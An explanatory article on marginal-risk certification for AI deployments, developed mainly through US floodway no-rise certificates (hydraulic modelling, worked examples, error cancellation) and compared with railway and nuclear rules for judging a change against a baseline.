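# Third-party certification that a deployment adds no risk above a baseline

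## What does it mean to certify that a deployment adds no risk?

A landowner wants to build on low ground beside a river. The building will take up space that floodwater would otherwise fill, so in a large flood the water may rise higher on other people's land, upstream or downstream. The landowner would benefit from the building while exposing the neighbours to extra flood risk.

United States law handles this case with a *no-rise certificate*. Before anyone builds in a floodway, which is the river channel and the land beside it that a community keeps open to carry a large flood, an engineering analysis must show how the project would affect flood heights. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's guidance page *No-Rise Certification for Floodways* describes the certificate as a record of that analysis, signed by a registered professional engineer. The engineer certifies only that the project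 will not add to the neighbours' flood risk, which may already be serious.

Writers on artificial intelligence make the same kind of comparison when they discuss *marginal risk*, the risk that an AI system adds to what was there before. Under *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. A certificate would also require a named person to sign for the comparison.

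The general claim runs as follows. For each affected party, risk with the deployment minus risk at the baseline is at most the tolerance, under stated conditions and with stated confidence. In symbols:

$$R_i(\text{with}) - R_i(\text{baseline}) \le \tau \quad \text{for every affected party } i$$

The *baseline* is the situation without the deployment, and the *tolerance* τ is the largest increase that still counts as "no added risk". The difference on the left is the *added risk*. Its first term, the total risk that party *i* faces from all sources, is the *absolute risk*.

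The subscript *i* means that the claim must hold for each party separately. If it only had to hold on average, a project could make ten households much less safe as long as it made a thousand others slightly safer. The flood rule forbids that trade. Louisiana DOTD's *Procedures for "No-Rise" Certification For Proposed Developments in the Regulatory Floodway* (2024), guidance from the state's transportation department, requires zero rise at every cross-section of the river in the engineer's model, so a fall in one place cannot offset a rise in another.

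### What the certificate has to fix

Two certificates can use the same words and promise very different things, depending on how they define their terms. One such term is the "others" whom the certificate protects. The federal rule that Louisiana DOTD quotes bars building in the floodway unless analysis shows no increase in flood levels "within the community", meaning a local jurisdiction. That wording doesn't cover a household just over the boundary, even though flood levels could rise there too. An AI deployment has no comparable geographic area, so its certifier would have to decide whether "others" means everyone a user might harm, and whether it includes the users themselves.

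The flood rule's baseline is the river as it stands just before the project, including whatever people have built since the official flood study. The baseline for AI is less settled. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) leaves open whether it should include existing AI systems and, if so, whether a company may count its own earlier systems or only its competitors' systems.

A no-rise certificate uses the height of the water, in feet, during the flood that has a 1% chance of occurring in any year as a convenient stand-in for harm. General definitions of risk are more demanding. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) draws on a safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a statistical model for monitoring AI risk, defines risk as the expected magnitude of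 harm over a specified time horizon, which is the sum of the harms of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. On this definition, a model's risk can change with the data, the computing resources or the conditions of deployment, which is why the general claim includes "under stated conditions".

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that a limit on added risk should be an absolute quantity, such as a number of additional deaths per year, rather than a percentage of the baseline. It gives the example of heart attacks, which kill far more people than sharks do, so a 5% increase in heart attack deaths would mean far more additional deaths than a 5% increase in shark attack deaths.

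The method has to be fixed in advance too, or the applicant could choose whichever one gives the result it wants. Louisiana's engineers must use the same hydraulic model that produced the official flood map, unless they can show that it is unavailable or inappropriate.

FEMA reads "any increase" as anything above 0.00 feet. Because that limit is stated to two decimal places, a rise of one millimetre would round down to zero. Indiana's Department of Natural Resources applies a tolerance of 0.14 feet of cumulative rise under the state's Flood Control Act, but warns applicants that projects in federally mapped floodways should also meet the no-rise rule. The same stretch of river can therefore have two tolerances at once. Hydraulics alone could not have determined either, because each depends on a judgment about how much rise is too much.

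A certificate also needs a signatory who can be held accountable. Louisiana's form includes the engineer's name, licence number and embossed seal, and under its instructions an engineer who fails to follow the guidance may be reported to the state licensing board. A local official must then review and approve the submission before issuing a permit. The State of Utah's *No-Rise Certification Evaluation Checklists* (2024) list the items to check, including the seal, the date of the flood study in force, a description of the method, wording that covers both published and unpublished cross-sections, and any special conditions, such as restrictions on landscaping.

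The last element is the period of validity, which the flood forms treat loosely. Minnesota DNR's *Minnesota "No-Rise" Certification* (2026) has spaces for the date of signature and for the effective dates of the flood map and study, but none for an expiry date. That may be tolerable for a finished building, which stays much as it was when the engineer assessed it. Certification bodies in general have become more careful about expiry. ISO, the international standards organisation, added "expiry" as a defined term when it revised its basic vocabulary of conformity assessment in 2020. Software changes faster than buildings do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls for developers to re-test whenever training data, architecture, tool use or mode of release changes materially. Under that approach, a certificate would expire when such a change occurs rather than on a fixed date.

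### Claims that look similar

A certificate that a deployment adds no risk does not show that the total risk is acceptable, though people easily mistake one for the other. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two claims that a safety case can make. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An absolute claim is that the system is acceptably safe for its purpose, while a marginal claim is that it is at least as safe as an earlier version or some other comparator. Neither claim implies the other. Suppose, for example, that a regulator allows at most 10 expected flood deaths a year per million residents in total, and lets any one project add at most 1.

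| | Baseline | With the project | Added risk | Comparative test (at most 1) | Absolute test (at most 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley A | 50 | 50.5 | 0.5 | Pass | Fail |
| Valley B | 2 | 6 | 4 | Fail | Pass |

An engineer could truthfully certify the project in Valley A even though residents there live with five times the permitted risk. Refusing the project would hardly help them, because nearly all of that risk was already there. In Valley B, the project triples the risk but leaves everyone well under the limit. Residents might still reasonably object to having their risk tripled for the sake of someone else's building, and the project would fail the comparative test.

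A second mistake is to confuse this certification with certification that the developer followed its own procedures. The usual argument, as Lee and colleagues give it, is that the system adheres to the developer's safety framework and that no system that follows this framework poses unacceptable risks. An auditor who checks compliance tests only the first premise. The conclusion also depends on the second, which a compliance check can't establish. A similar distinction exists in older industries. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes certification of a product from certification of a management system, which is the way an organisation runs the connected parts of its business. A company can deserve certification for its management system even if its product would fail product certification.

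The certificate also does not show that a project's benefits exceed its harms. A flood wall that protects a thousand houses but raises the water by six inches at ten others may well be worth building, yet it fails the no-rise test. A project that benefits no one passes if it does not raise the water. An engineer's certification cannot settle whether the ten households should accept the wall, perhaps in return for compensation.

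### Who signs, and what the signature amounts to

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process, organisation or person meets specified requirements. The assessor can be the supplier (the first party), the buyer or user (the second party), or someone independent of both (a third party). A supplier that vouches for its own product issues a supplier's declaration of conformity. Carnahan and Phelps say this is generally suitable where a failure would have minor consequences, or where penalties and recalls can deal with it.

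An *audit* is a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering records and other information and judging how far they meet the requirements. *Certification* is a third party's formal statement, after reviewing such evidence, that something meets the requirements. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency that advises the president, states that certifying AI requires an independent evaluation first. *Accreditation* is an outside body's formal statement that the certifier is competent to certify. The 2020 edition of the international vocabulary, as NIST reproduces it, counts both certification and accreditation as forms of conformity assessment.

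People who audit AI systems do not always use these terms in the same way. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of the AI assurance trade, calls an assessor under contract to the company a second party and reserves "third party" for an assessor with no such contract. It also uses "certification" only for the recognition of people's competence, while NIST's primer applies the term to products and organisations too. An engineer hired by the landowner is a third party under the older definition, because the engineer is neither the builder nor the user, but a second party under the definition in *Going pro?*. Groves and colleagues note that both kinds of work are sometimes called an "independent audit", so a reader who sees that phrase still has to find out who chose the auditor and who paid.

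### Why regulators ask for a difference

The total risk of a deployment is hard to estimate. *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Abrahamsson, 2002) describes a European exercise in which seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage facility. Their estimates of how often an accident would kill 100 people or more ranged over two orders of magnitude. A regulator with a fixed limit on absolute risk could have approved or refused the plant depending on which team it believed. It would also have needed to set that limit, and Sweden, where Abrahamsson was writing, had no national one. With a comparative test, the regulator doesn't have to decide how much total risk is acceptable.

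Comparisons do better because the same mistakes tend to enter both sides. If an analyst overestimates how often pipes burst, the error inflates the risk of both designs under comparison, and much of it drops out when the analyst subtracts. Let the two estimates have standard errors $\sigma_w$ (with the project) and $\sigma_b$ (at the baseline), and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The standard error of the difference is then

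$$\sigma_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_b^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_w\sigma_b}$$

Suppose two estimates of a flood level each have a standard error of 0.5 feet. The standard error of the difference between them is 0.07 feet if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.99, but it rises to 0.71 feet if ρ is zero, which is larger than the standard error of either estimate alone.

This explains an oddity in the flood rules. Louisiana DOTD lets an engineer who substitutes another model miss the official flood levels by up to half a foot, yet insists on a difference of 0.00. The combination makes sense because one model computes both the "before" and the "after", so most of its error is common to the two runs. (It also means that 0.00 describes two runs of a model. Nobody has measured the river.)

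The advantage disappears when the two sides need different methods. Abrahamsson's example of a good comparison is between two possible locations for the same road. Comparing the transport of dangerous goods by rail and by road is less reliable, because the analyst may estimate the two risks quite differently and the errors need not match. A comparison of criminals with and without an AI system could resemble either example, depending on whether the evaluator tests both groups the same way or tests one and guesses at the other.

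Conservative assumptions can also distort a comparison of risks. El-Shanawany (2014), in *Understanding Relative Risk*, considers a nuclear safety system with two independent barriers, one of which operators take out of service for maintenance. If each barrier fails once in 1,000 demands, removing one raises the chance of total failure from one in a million to one in a thousand, a 1,000-fold increase. An analyst who cautiously assumes one failure in 100 finds only a 100-fold increase, but makes the absolute increase about ten times too large. An analyst who is cautious only about the baseline, and so overstates the existing risk, makes the deployment's added risk look smaller than it is. A comparative certificate that cites "conservative assumptions" is therefore not reassuring unless the reader knows whether they apply to the baseline, the deployment or both.

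A sound certificate can still leave out some risks. The no-rise form covers only one size of flood, so a project could pass even if it made a rarer, larger flood worse. The form also does not cover faster water that erodes a neighbour's bank without rising any higher. For open-weight AI, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that a baseline comparison at release does not settle how much harm the release could cause downstream.

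Comparing a deployment's risk with a baseline helps least when there is no baseline risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, largely from historical frequencies and past cases, and then estimates how much the models add. It makes an exception for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because these have no such baseline. In those scenarios the added risk is the total risk, so the certifier has to estimate the total without a historical record to start from.

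## How does an engineer certify that a building will not raise the flood level?

Each detailed flood map is based on a computer model of the river, which serves as the baseline. An engineer who wants to certify a building can usually get a copy of this model. The engineer runs it first without the building and then with it, and compares the water levels. Most of the procedure is meant to ensure that the building is the only difference between the two runs.

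### What the rule forbids

In the federal rule, the *base flood* is the flood with a 1% chance of happening in any given year. People often call it the 100-year flood, which makes it sound more remote than it is. The chance of at least one such flood during a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

The floodway must be wide enough to carry the base flood without raising the water level by more than a designated height, usually one foot, according to the North Carolina Department of Public Safety's *NC NFIP Guidance Document #1* (2017), a guide to how the state reviews no-rise submissions. To draw the boundary, mapping engineers use a computer to simulate filling in the floodplain from both edges inward until the flood has risen by the permitted amount. The land still open is the floodway, and the filled land is the *fringe*.

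The no-rise rule, 44 CFR 60.3(d)(3), makes refusal the default, so the applicant has to supply the evidence. It applies to any *encroachment* on the floodway, including fill, new construction and substantial improvements. FEMA does not issue the permits. Indiana DNR explains that communities adopt the rule to take part in the federal flood insurance programme.

Some projects are too small to be worth modelling. Arkansas's no-rise guidance waives the hydraulic analysis for signposts, for wire fences that a flood would soon push over, and for small buildings in the *conveyance shadow* of a larger one, where water already flows around the larger building. North Carolina has a similar list, which also includes park benches set parallel to the flow, but it still requires an engineer to certify that these projects cause no rise.

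### Five versions of the same river

In all other cases, the engineer works through a sequence of models. The state guides describe this sequence in nearly the same words as FEMA's Region X office (2013), which covers the Pacific Northwest.

1. The *effective model* is the one behind the current flood map. The engineer requests it from FEMA or the state. If nobody can find it, North Carolina has the engineer build a model that reproduces the published results.
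2. The *duplicate effective model* is the same model run on the engineer's own computer, to check that it gives the official answer there too.
3. The *corrected effective model* fixes mistakes and adds cross-sections or a better ground survey. It must leave out anything people have built since the date of the official model.
4. The *existing conditions model* adds those later changes, together with newly surveyed cross-sections at the site. This is the baseline.
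5. The *proposed conditions model* adds the project.

The certificate depends on the difference between the last two model runs. The earlier steps keep unrelated corrections out of that difference. Suppose the official model assumes that the riverbanks are rougher than they are. Correcting the roughness would lower the computed flood level, perhaps by several inches. If an engineer made that correction only in the final run, it could hide a real rise caused by the building.

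The state guides also prohibit several other modeling choices that could hide a rise. In North Carolina, an owner who has already built part of the project without a permit cannot count that part as part of the existing river. The engineer must either include it with the proposed work or have the owner remove it. Louisiana DOTD does not let engineers raise the baseline to account for neglected maintenance of an altered channel. North Carolina also tells engineers not to adjust the floodway's edges to get a better result, and to change the quantity of floodwater only if the original figure contains an obvious and significant error. The proposed model must include parts of the project outside the floodway, such as the earth ramps leading to a bridge.

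The comparison has to extend far enough to catch effects away from the site. The Region X guidance suggests about a mile in each direction, depending on the slope of the stream. Louisiana also requires the engineer to keep extending the model until two consecutive cross-sections upstream, and two downstream, show a change of 0.00 feet. A fall in the water level at the edge of the project does not meet this requirement, because it shows that the project is still affecting the river there.

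North Carolina asks for the comparison twice, and neither pair of runs may show an increase. In one pair, the base flood spreads over the floodplain as it is now. In the other, the flood is confined to the floodway, as if people had already filled the fringe.

### How the model finds the water level

FEMA says that the supporting data should come from the "standard step-backwater" model used to draw the floodway. A model of this kind divides the river into cross-sections, which are slices across the valley, and balances the water's energy between each slice and the next. Engineers measure that energy as *head*, in feet of water. Fantina (2018), in *Floodplain Engineering*, gives the balance as

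$$Y_2 + Z_2 + \frac{\alpha_2 V_2^2}{2g} = Y_1 + Z_1 + \frac{\alpha_1 V_1^2}{2g} + h_e$$

Section 1 is downstream and section 2 is upstream. At each section:

- *Y* is the depth of the water and *Z* is the elevation of the channel bed, so *Y* + *Z* is the water level that appears in the certificate.
- *V* is the average speed of the water.
- *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 32.2 feet per second squared.
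- α is a coefficient that corrects for uneven speed, since water moves faster in the main channel than over flooded fields.
- *h*ₑ is the head that the water loses between the two sections.

The third term on the left, α*V*²/2*g*, is the *velocity head*. A common way to calculate the loss is

$$h_e = L\left(\frac{2Q}{K_1 + K_2}\right)^2 + C\left|\frac{\alpha_2 V_2^2}{2g} - \frac{\alpha_1 V_1^2}{2g}\right|, \qquad K = \frac{1.486}{n}\,A\,R^{2/3}$$

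The first part of *h*ₑ accounts for friction. *L* is the distance between the sections, *Q* is the flow in cubic feet per second, and *K* is the *conveyance*, which measures how easily a section carries water. Conveyance depends on the area of flow *A*, the roughness *n*, and the hydraulic radius *R*, which is the area divided by the length of bed and bank that the water touches. The second part accounts for turbulence when the flow narrows or widens, and *C* is a coefficient for how abruptly it does so.

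A building reduces the flow area *A*, so the same quantity of water has to move faster and loses more head.

The calculation usually starts at the downstream end. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Standard Step Procedure* begins with a known or estimated water level at the lowest section and uses it to find the level at the next section upstream. The unknown level affects both the speed and the friction, so the program guesses a level, checks whether the two sides of the equation agree, and adjusts the guess until they do. Working upstream suits *subcritical* flow, in which the river moves more slowly than a ripple travels across it. An obstruction in such a river can raise the water upstream. Most models in North Carolina run on HEC-RAS, a program that the US Army Corps of Engineers first released in 1995, according to its *HEC RAS 5.0 Reference Manual*.

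### A worked example

This invented example is much simpler than a real river. A flood of 50,000 cubic feet per second flows 10 feet deep through an opening 1,000 feet wide, so it moves at 5 feet per second. The three cross-sections are 100 feet apart, and the bed slopes just enough to keep the depth constant. The roughness *n* is 0.04, α is 1, *R* equals the depth, and *C* is 0.1 where the flow narrows and 0.3 where it widens. The owner wants to put up a building that would block 40 of the 1,000 feet at the middle section.

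| Cross-section | Existing level (ft) | First design (ft) | Change (ft) | Redesign (ft) | Change (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 100.17 | 100.19 | +0.02 | 100.17 | 0.00 |
| Building site | 100.08 | 100.06 | −0.02 | 100.08 | 0.00 |
| Downstream | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |

With the first design, the water level falls slightly beside the building, because the water speeds up there to 5.2 feet per second and some of its height turns into velocity head. Upstream, the level rises. The energy equation gives the upstream level as the level at the site, plus the velocity head there, plus the loss between the two sections, minus the upstream velocity head:

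$$\text{Without the building: } 100.0841 + 0.3882 + 0.0841 - 0.3882 = 100.1682$$

$$\text{With the building: } 100.0635 + 0.4230 + 0.0912 - 0.3864 = 100.1913$$

The flood level rises by 0.023 feet, or 0.02 feet to the precision of the certificate. That rise of about a quarter of an inch is enough to fail certification, and the fall in flood level at the site cannot offset it.

The owner could shrink the building or move it out of the floodway. The owner could also make room for the water if an old bank of dredged soil stands above flood level elsewhere in the floodway at the middle cross-section. Digging away 40 feet of the bank's width would restore the 1,000-foot opening and return every flood level to its existing value. The engineer could then certify the design, although a real submission would need more than these three cross-sections.

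The owner must then keep the new opening clear. North Carolina calls such a strip a *conveyance easement* and wants it permanently marked on the property plat. Officials check these easements when they visit a community, and failing to maintain one may violate the local flood ordinance.

Some states apply the zero-rise limit less strictly than Louisiana does. North Carolina may accept a rise inside a bridge section if, for example, the builder has raised the underside of the bridge and this lowers the water level upstream.

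### What the engineer's seal means

North Carolina's guide says that the design engineer should seal the certificate, so the certifier may be the person who designed the project rather than a disinterested outsider.

According to FEMA, the local community reviews the submission before issuing a permit and must keep the records. The federal rule sets no qualification for the reviewer, and a small town might not employ anyone who can run a hydraulic model. North Carolina offers its municipalities a free review, generally in under four weeks, but the state only gives an opinion on whether the submission meets the rule and leaves the approval to the community. In Louisiana, a community can ask FEMA for unofficial comments on a no-rise submission. To get official comments, it has to apply for a conditional map revision, a separate and more demanding procedure.

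The certificate's wording is narrower than its name suggests. In Louisiana and Arkansas, the engineer certifies that the attached data "supports the fact" that the development would not raise the flood level. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) also defines certification narrowly, at 44 CFR 65.2. Certifying data means stating that it is accurate to the best of the certifier's knowledge, and certifying an analysis means stating that it was performed correctly and in line with sound engineering practice. Neither is a warranty or guarantee of performance.

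That definition applies only to Part 65 of the regulations, which deals with flood maps, while the no-rise rule is in Part 60. The definition is still a good guide to what an engineer can reasonably promise. If the neighbour's house floods after construction, the flood alone does not make the certificate false. The neighbour would have to show that the engineer used bad data or did the analysis badly.

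The same definition treats a certification of "as built" conditions as a separate statement that the structure is in place, functions fully and follows the certified plans. A no-rise certificate covers a proposed design, so it no longer describes the building if the builder makes the walls ten feet longer than the drawings show.

### When a rise is unavoidable

A new bridge may raise the flood level slightly no matter where its piers are placed. The project can still proceed, but the community must first obtain a Conditional Letter of Map Revision, FEMA's provisional approval of a change to the flood map. After construction, a Letter of Map Revision makes the change official.

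The application must include much that a no-rise submission does not. Under 44 CFR 65.12, the applicant must evaluate alternatives that would avoid the excess rise and explain why they are not feasible. Every affected property owner must receive an individual legal notice explaining the impact on their land, and the chief executives of other affected communities must agree. Someone must also certify that no structures stand in the area that the higher flood would affect.

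The notice must go to owners outside the community as well as inside it, so this route protects some people left out by the no-rise rule, which covers only rises "within the community". Louisiana's no-rise guidance includes no such notice. A neighbour would receive a letter about an admitted rise of half an inch, but might never hear about a building certified to cause no rise, and so would have no reason to question the engineer's calculation.

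### How far do shared errors cancel?

The half-foot allowance for substitute models makes sense only if errors common to both runs largely cancel, but the guides do not discuss whether they do. The State of Utah applies the same margin to the duplicate of the official model, and accepts a larger discrepancy if the engineer can justify it.

Suppose the engineer studying the invented river starts both runs half a foot too high at the downstream section. The two upstream levels are then 100.64 and 100.66 feet instead of 100.17 and 100.19, so each is almost half a foot wrong. But the computed rise only changes from 0.023 to 0.020 feet, and the design still fails by 0.02 feet after rounding. If the mistake had affected only the run with the building, the computed rise would have been 0.49 feet.

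More generally, let θ be some input to the model, such as the starting level or the roughness, and let δθ be the error in it. If *W* is the computed water level, the resulting error in the rise is approximately

$$\left(\frac{\partial W_{\text{with}}}{\partial \theta} - \frac{\partial W_{\text{without}}}{\partial \theta}\right)\delta\theta$$

The error cancels to the extent that the water level responds to θ in the same way with and without the building, as it very nearly does when θ is the starting level.

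The argument fails if the two runs use different software. HEC-2, the program that HEC-RAS replaced, solves the same energy equation but adds up conveyance across the floodplain differently, as CivilGEO's *Computational Differences Between HEC‑RAS and HEC‑2* explains. An engineer who compared an old HEC-2 baseline with a new HEC-RAS run would attribute the difference caused by the software to the building. The duplicate model prevents this by reproducing the baseline in the engineer's own software before anything else changes.

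A second kind of failure is harder to catch, because it can occur even when both runs share the software and all the inputs. The coefficient *C* matters only where the water changes speed. In the invented river, the speed is constant until someone puts up the building, so *C* has no effect at all on the baseline. It has a large effect on the rise:

| *C* where the flow narrows / widens | Existing upstream level (ft) | Rise with the first design (ft) |
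|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 100.17 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 / 0.3 | 100.17 | 0.023 |
| 0.3 / 0.5 | 100.17 | 0.038 |

Engineers commonly use the middle pair of coefficients for gradual changes in width and the last pair around bridges. All three versions match the official flood levels perfectly and so pass the half-foot check, yet the largest rise is almost five times the smallest. North Carolina's guide lists inappropriate expansion and contraction coefficients among the errors that engineers may need to correct in official models. Agreement with the official profile shows that a model describes the existing river adequately, but the certificate also depends on whether the model responds correctly to a new obstruction, which this agreement does not show.

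The redesign is less vulnerable to this error than the first design would be, because it restores the original opening and so gives a rise of 0.00 feet with any of the three pairs. However, that result depends on a different simplification. A one-dimensional model like this one assigns a single water level to the whole width of a cross-section, so in the model an opening on one bank fully offsets a building on the other. In a real flood, water might still pile up against the building and spill onto the property next door. A two-dimensional model, which calculates levels over a grid, could show this. Louisiana's guidance allows such models but does not require them.

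### What a zero leaves out

The largest gap comes from the way engineers draw the floodway, which allows filling in the fringe to raise the base flood by up to a foot. *Floodplain Facts #12*, a fact sheet for floodplain managers, explains that projects in the fringe therefore need no encroachment analysis. A foot is fifty times the rise that ruled out the first design in the example. The flood level at a riverside house could rise by many inches over the years without anyone breaking the no-rise rule. On streams without a mapped floodway, a separate federal rule allows a cumulative rise of one foot from all existing and proposed development, which creates the further problem of keeping track of each project's contribution.

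The certificate covers only the base flood, so it can miss harm from smaller or larger floods. A building might obstruct a smaller, more frequent flood but make little difference to the base flood, which would spread around it. By contrast, when a community wants to revise the map of a river with established flood levels, FEMA requires the new analysis to cover the same floods as the official study, such as the 10-, 50-, 100- and 500-year floods. Some communities hold projects to a rarer flood or to projected future conditions, and North Carolina expects the no-rise model to follow any such local standard.

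Both runs also use the official quantity of floodwater, which may be out of date. If the real 1% flood has grown since the study, because of new paving upstream or heavier rain, an engineer who follows every instruction will still certify the effect on a smaller flood than the one that now has a 1% chance each year. There is a fair reason to leave the figure alone, since correcting it in one submission would make that submission inconsistent with the map and with every other project on the river.

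A search found no study of how accurate no-rise certificates are, or of how carefully communities review them. Accuracy would be hard to measure directly because the base flood may not arrive for decades, and even then nobody can observe the same flood without the building. Researchers could instead ask independent engineers to rerun a sample of past submissions and count how many still show 0.00 feet of rise. The records should be available, since communities have to keep them for the projects they permit. In well-documented cases in other industries, certifiers have signed statements they knew to be false, and the reruns might catch some false certificates of this kind as well as honest mistakes.

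## How do railways, nuclear plants and automated vehicles test for "no worse than before"?

A no-rise certificate protects each neighbour separately, allows no increase, and does not depend on how dangerous the river already was. Regulators of railways, nuclear plants and automated vehicles also compare risk before and after a change, but each field's rule differs from the flood rule on at least one of these points.

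### Railways

French railway engineers use a test called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". The 1999 edition of EN 50126, a European standard for railway reliability and safety, describes it in an annex. Under GAMAB, a new guided transport system, such as a metro line, must be at least as safe overall as any equivalent existing system. Because the comparison covers total risk, a designer may accept more risk at the doors in exchange for less risk of collision.

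One route to approval under EU law works in much the same way, though the law does not use the French term. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) established the current Common Safety Method, which has applied since May 2015 to technical, operational and organisational changes on the railways. The *proposer* is whoever wants to make the change, such as a train operator, track owner or manufacturer.

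Unless national rules settle the matter, the proposer decides whether the change affects safety and, if so, whether it is significant. The proposer uses expert judgement to assess significance on six points: how bad a failure could credibly be, how novel the change is, how complex it is, how hard it would be to monitor, how hard it would be to reverse, and how much it adds to other recent changes that were not judged significant. If the change is not significant, the proposer only has to record its reasons. The party that wants the change therefore often decides whether an independent assessor reviews it.

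For a significant change, the proposer lists the hazards and shows that each is acceptable in one or more of three ways:

1. A *code of practice*, meaning a widely recognised set of rules, already controls the hazard.
2. A similar *reference system* already covers the hazard, and the new system is at least as safe.
3. An *explicit risk estimate* meets criteria based on EU or national law.

The second route, which compares the change with a reference system, is the closest to GAMAB. American regulators clear many medical devices through a similar comparison with a product already on sale. The reference system must have similar functions, operate in similar conditions and have proved acceptably safe in use. Unlike the baseline in the flood rule, it must also still qualify for approval today in the country where the change will happen. A 1960s signalling system may still be running lawfully,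 but a proposer cannot use it as the baseline if the authorities would no longer approve it.

Proposers estimate risk explicitly for hazards that the other two routes don't cover. A 2015 amendment set two targets for electronic equipment and software. If a failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, the proposer need not reduce the risk further if the failure occurs at most once in a billion operating hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). For an accident that would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the limit is once in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 8,000 hours a year, would take 125 years to reach a billion hours.

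The existing level of safety still matters on this route. A country may demand a stricter target if it needs one to maintain that level, and a proposer may use a weaker one after showing that the level would not fall. The estimate must also be robust, so minor changes in the assumptions must not lead to significantly different safety requirements. The estimate for the building on the invented river would have difficulty meeting this rule, because the computed rise depended heavily on one pair of coefficients.

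An *assessment body* then reviews how the proposer applied the method, and the results. It must be accredited or officially recognised, and competent in risk management and the relevant parts of the railway. But the proposer usually appoints the body, which may be part of the proposer's own organisation, much as Boeing employees carried out some of the regulator's checks on the 737 MAX.

The assessment body writes a report, but the proposer decides how to act on it and may reject its conclusions after documenting the reasons. The proposer also signs the final declaration that all identified hazards are controlled to an acceptable level. The result is closer to an independently reviewed supplier's declaration of conformity than to a third-party certificate.

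Another assessment body is not allowed to question the report when the same system goes into use under the same conditions with equivalent criteria. Manufacturers therefore don't have to repeat the whole argument in every country, but a mistake in the first report can carry over to other countries.

The railway industry's own standards have also moved towards independent review. IEC (2025), the international body for electrical standards, added a section on independent safety assessment when it replaced its 2002 railway standard.

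### Nuclear plants

The operator of an American nuclear plant may make some changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The rule that separates these from other changes is 10 CFR 50.59. According to the text in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator must apply for a licence amendment if a change would do any of the following:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or the consequences of an accident that the plant's safety report already covers;
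- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or the consequences of a malfunction in equipment important to safety;
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material;
- depart from the methods of evaluation in the safety report.

The rule treats these as eight separate criteria. A change that makes a new type of accident possible needs approval even if it reduces every risk already in the report. An operator cannot avoid seeking approval by arguing that the plant is safer overall.

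The last criterion addresses the same problem as the duplicate model in floodway engineering. NRC staff concluded in 1997 that comparing results from two different methods was not valid, and that the operator should use the same accepted method to analyse the plant before and after the change.

The written tolerance used to be stricter. The older criterion was whether the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased", as NRC (1998) worded it when proposing the replacement. Operators applied the old criteria inconsistently. In March 1998, the Commission directed its staff to propose a rule that would allow "minimal" increases (NRC, 1999).

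The current rule gives no figure for "minimal". The operator writes the evaluation and keeps it on file. No third party has to sign it, but the operator sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

Part of that may soon change. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that the agency released a large package of proposed rules on 1 July 2026 and took comments until 31 August. The text of the proposal, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let operators use calculated accident frequencies to show that an increase in the likelihood of an accident or malfunction is minimal. Operators could also change some methods of evaluation without prior approval, provided the NRC had approved their programme for checking that such methods are credible. The NRC would then rely more on the operator's procedure and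 less on its own review of each method.

### Placing a change in the NRC's regions

When a plant does need approval, the operator can support its application with a *probabilistic risk assessment*, a model of the ways an accident could unfold and how often each would happen. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, explains how the agency judges the results using two measures. *Core damage frequency* is the predicted rate of severe damage to the reactor's fuel. *Large early release frequency* is the predicted rate of large escapes of radioactive material before emergency action can protect people nearby.

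| Region | Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the application |
|---|---|---|
| III | Below 10⁻⁶ | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the total |
| II | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 10⁻⁴ |
| I | Above 10⁻⁵ | Does not normally consider it |

Each figure for large early releases is a tenth of the corresponding figure for core damage, and a change has to satisfy both sets. A total core-damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year means an average of one core-damage accident every 10,000 years at a single reactor, or one a century across a fleet of 100.

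Take an invented plant whose total core damage frequency is 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Its operator wants to keep a backup diesel generator out of service for 12 more days a year, so that mechanics can overhaul it while the reactor runs. During those days, the plant would be more vulnerable to a power cut, and core damage would occur at a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per year. The average increase over the year is

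$$\Delta\text{CDF} = (1.3\times10^{-4} - 4\times10^{-5}) \times \frac{12}{365} \approx 3\times10^{-6}$$

This puts the change in Region II. The new total is about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is below 10⁻⁴, so the NRC would consider the application. If one core-damage accident in 20 led to a large early release, the frequency of such releases would rise by 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is also in Region II. The operator would then have to show that the total frequency of such releases was below 10⁻⁵. A plant with a total core damage frequency of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ could not normally make the same change. It could still apply for three extra days, which would add only about 7 × 10⁻⁷, but the NRC might ask why the operator was not reducing the plant's risk instead.

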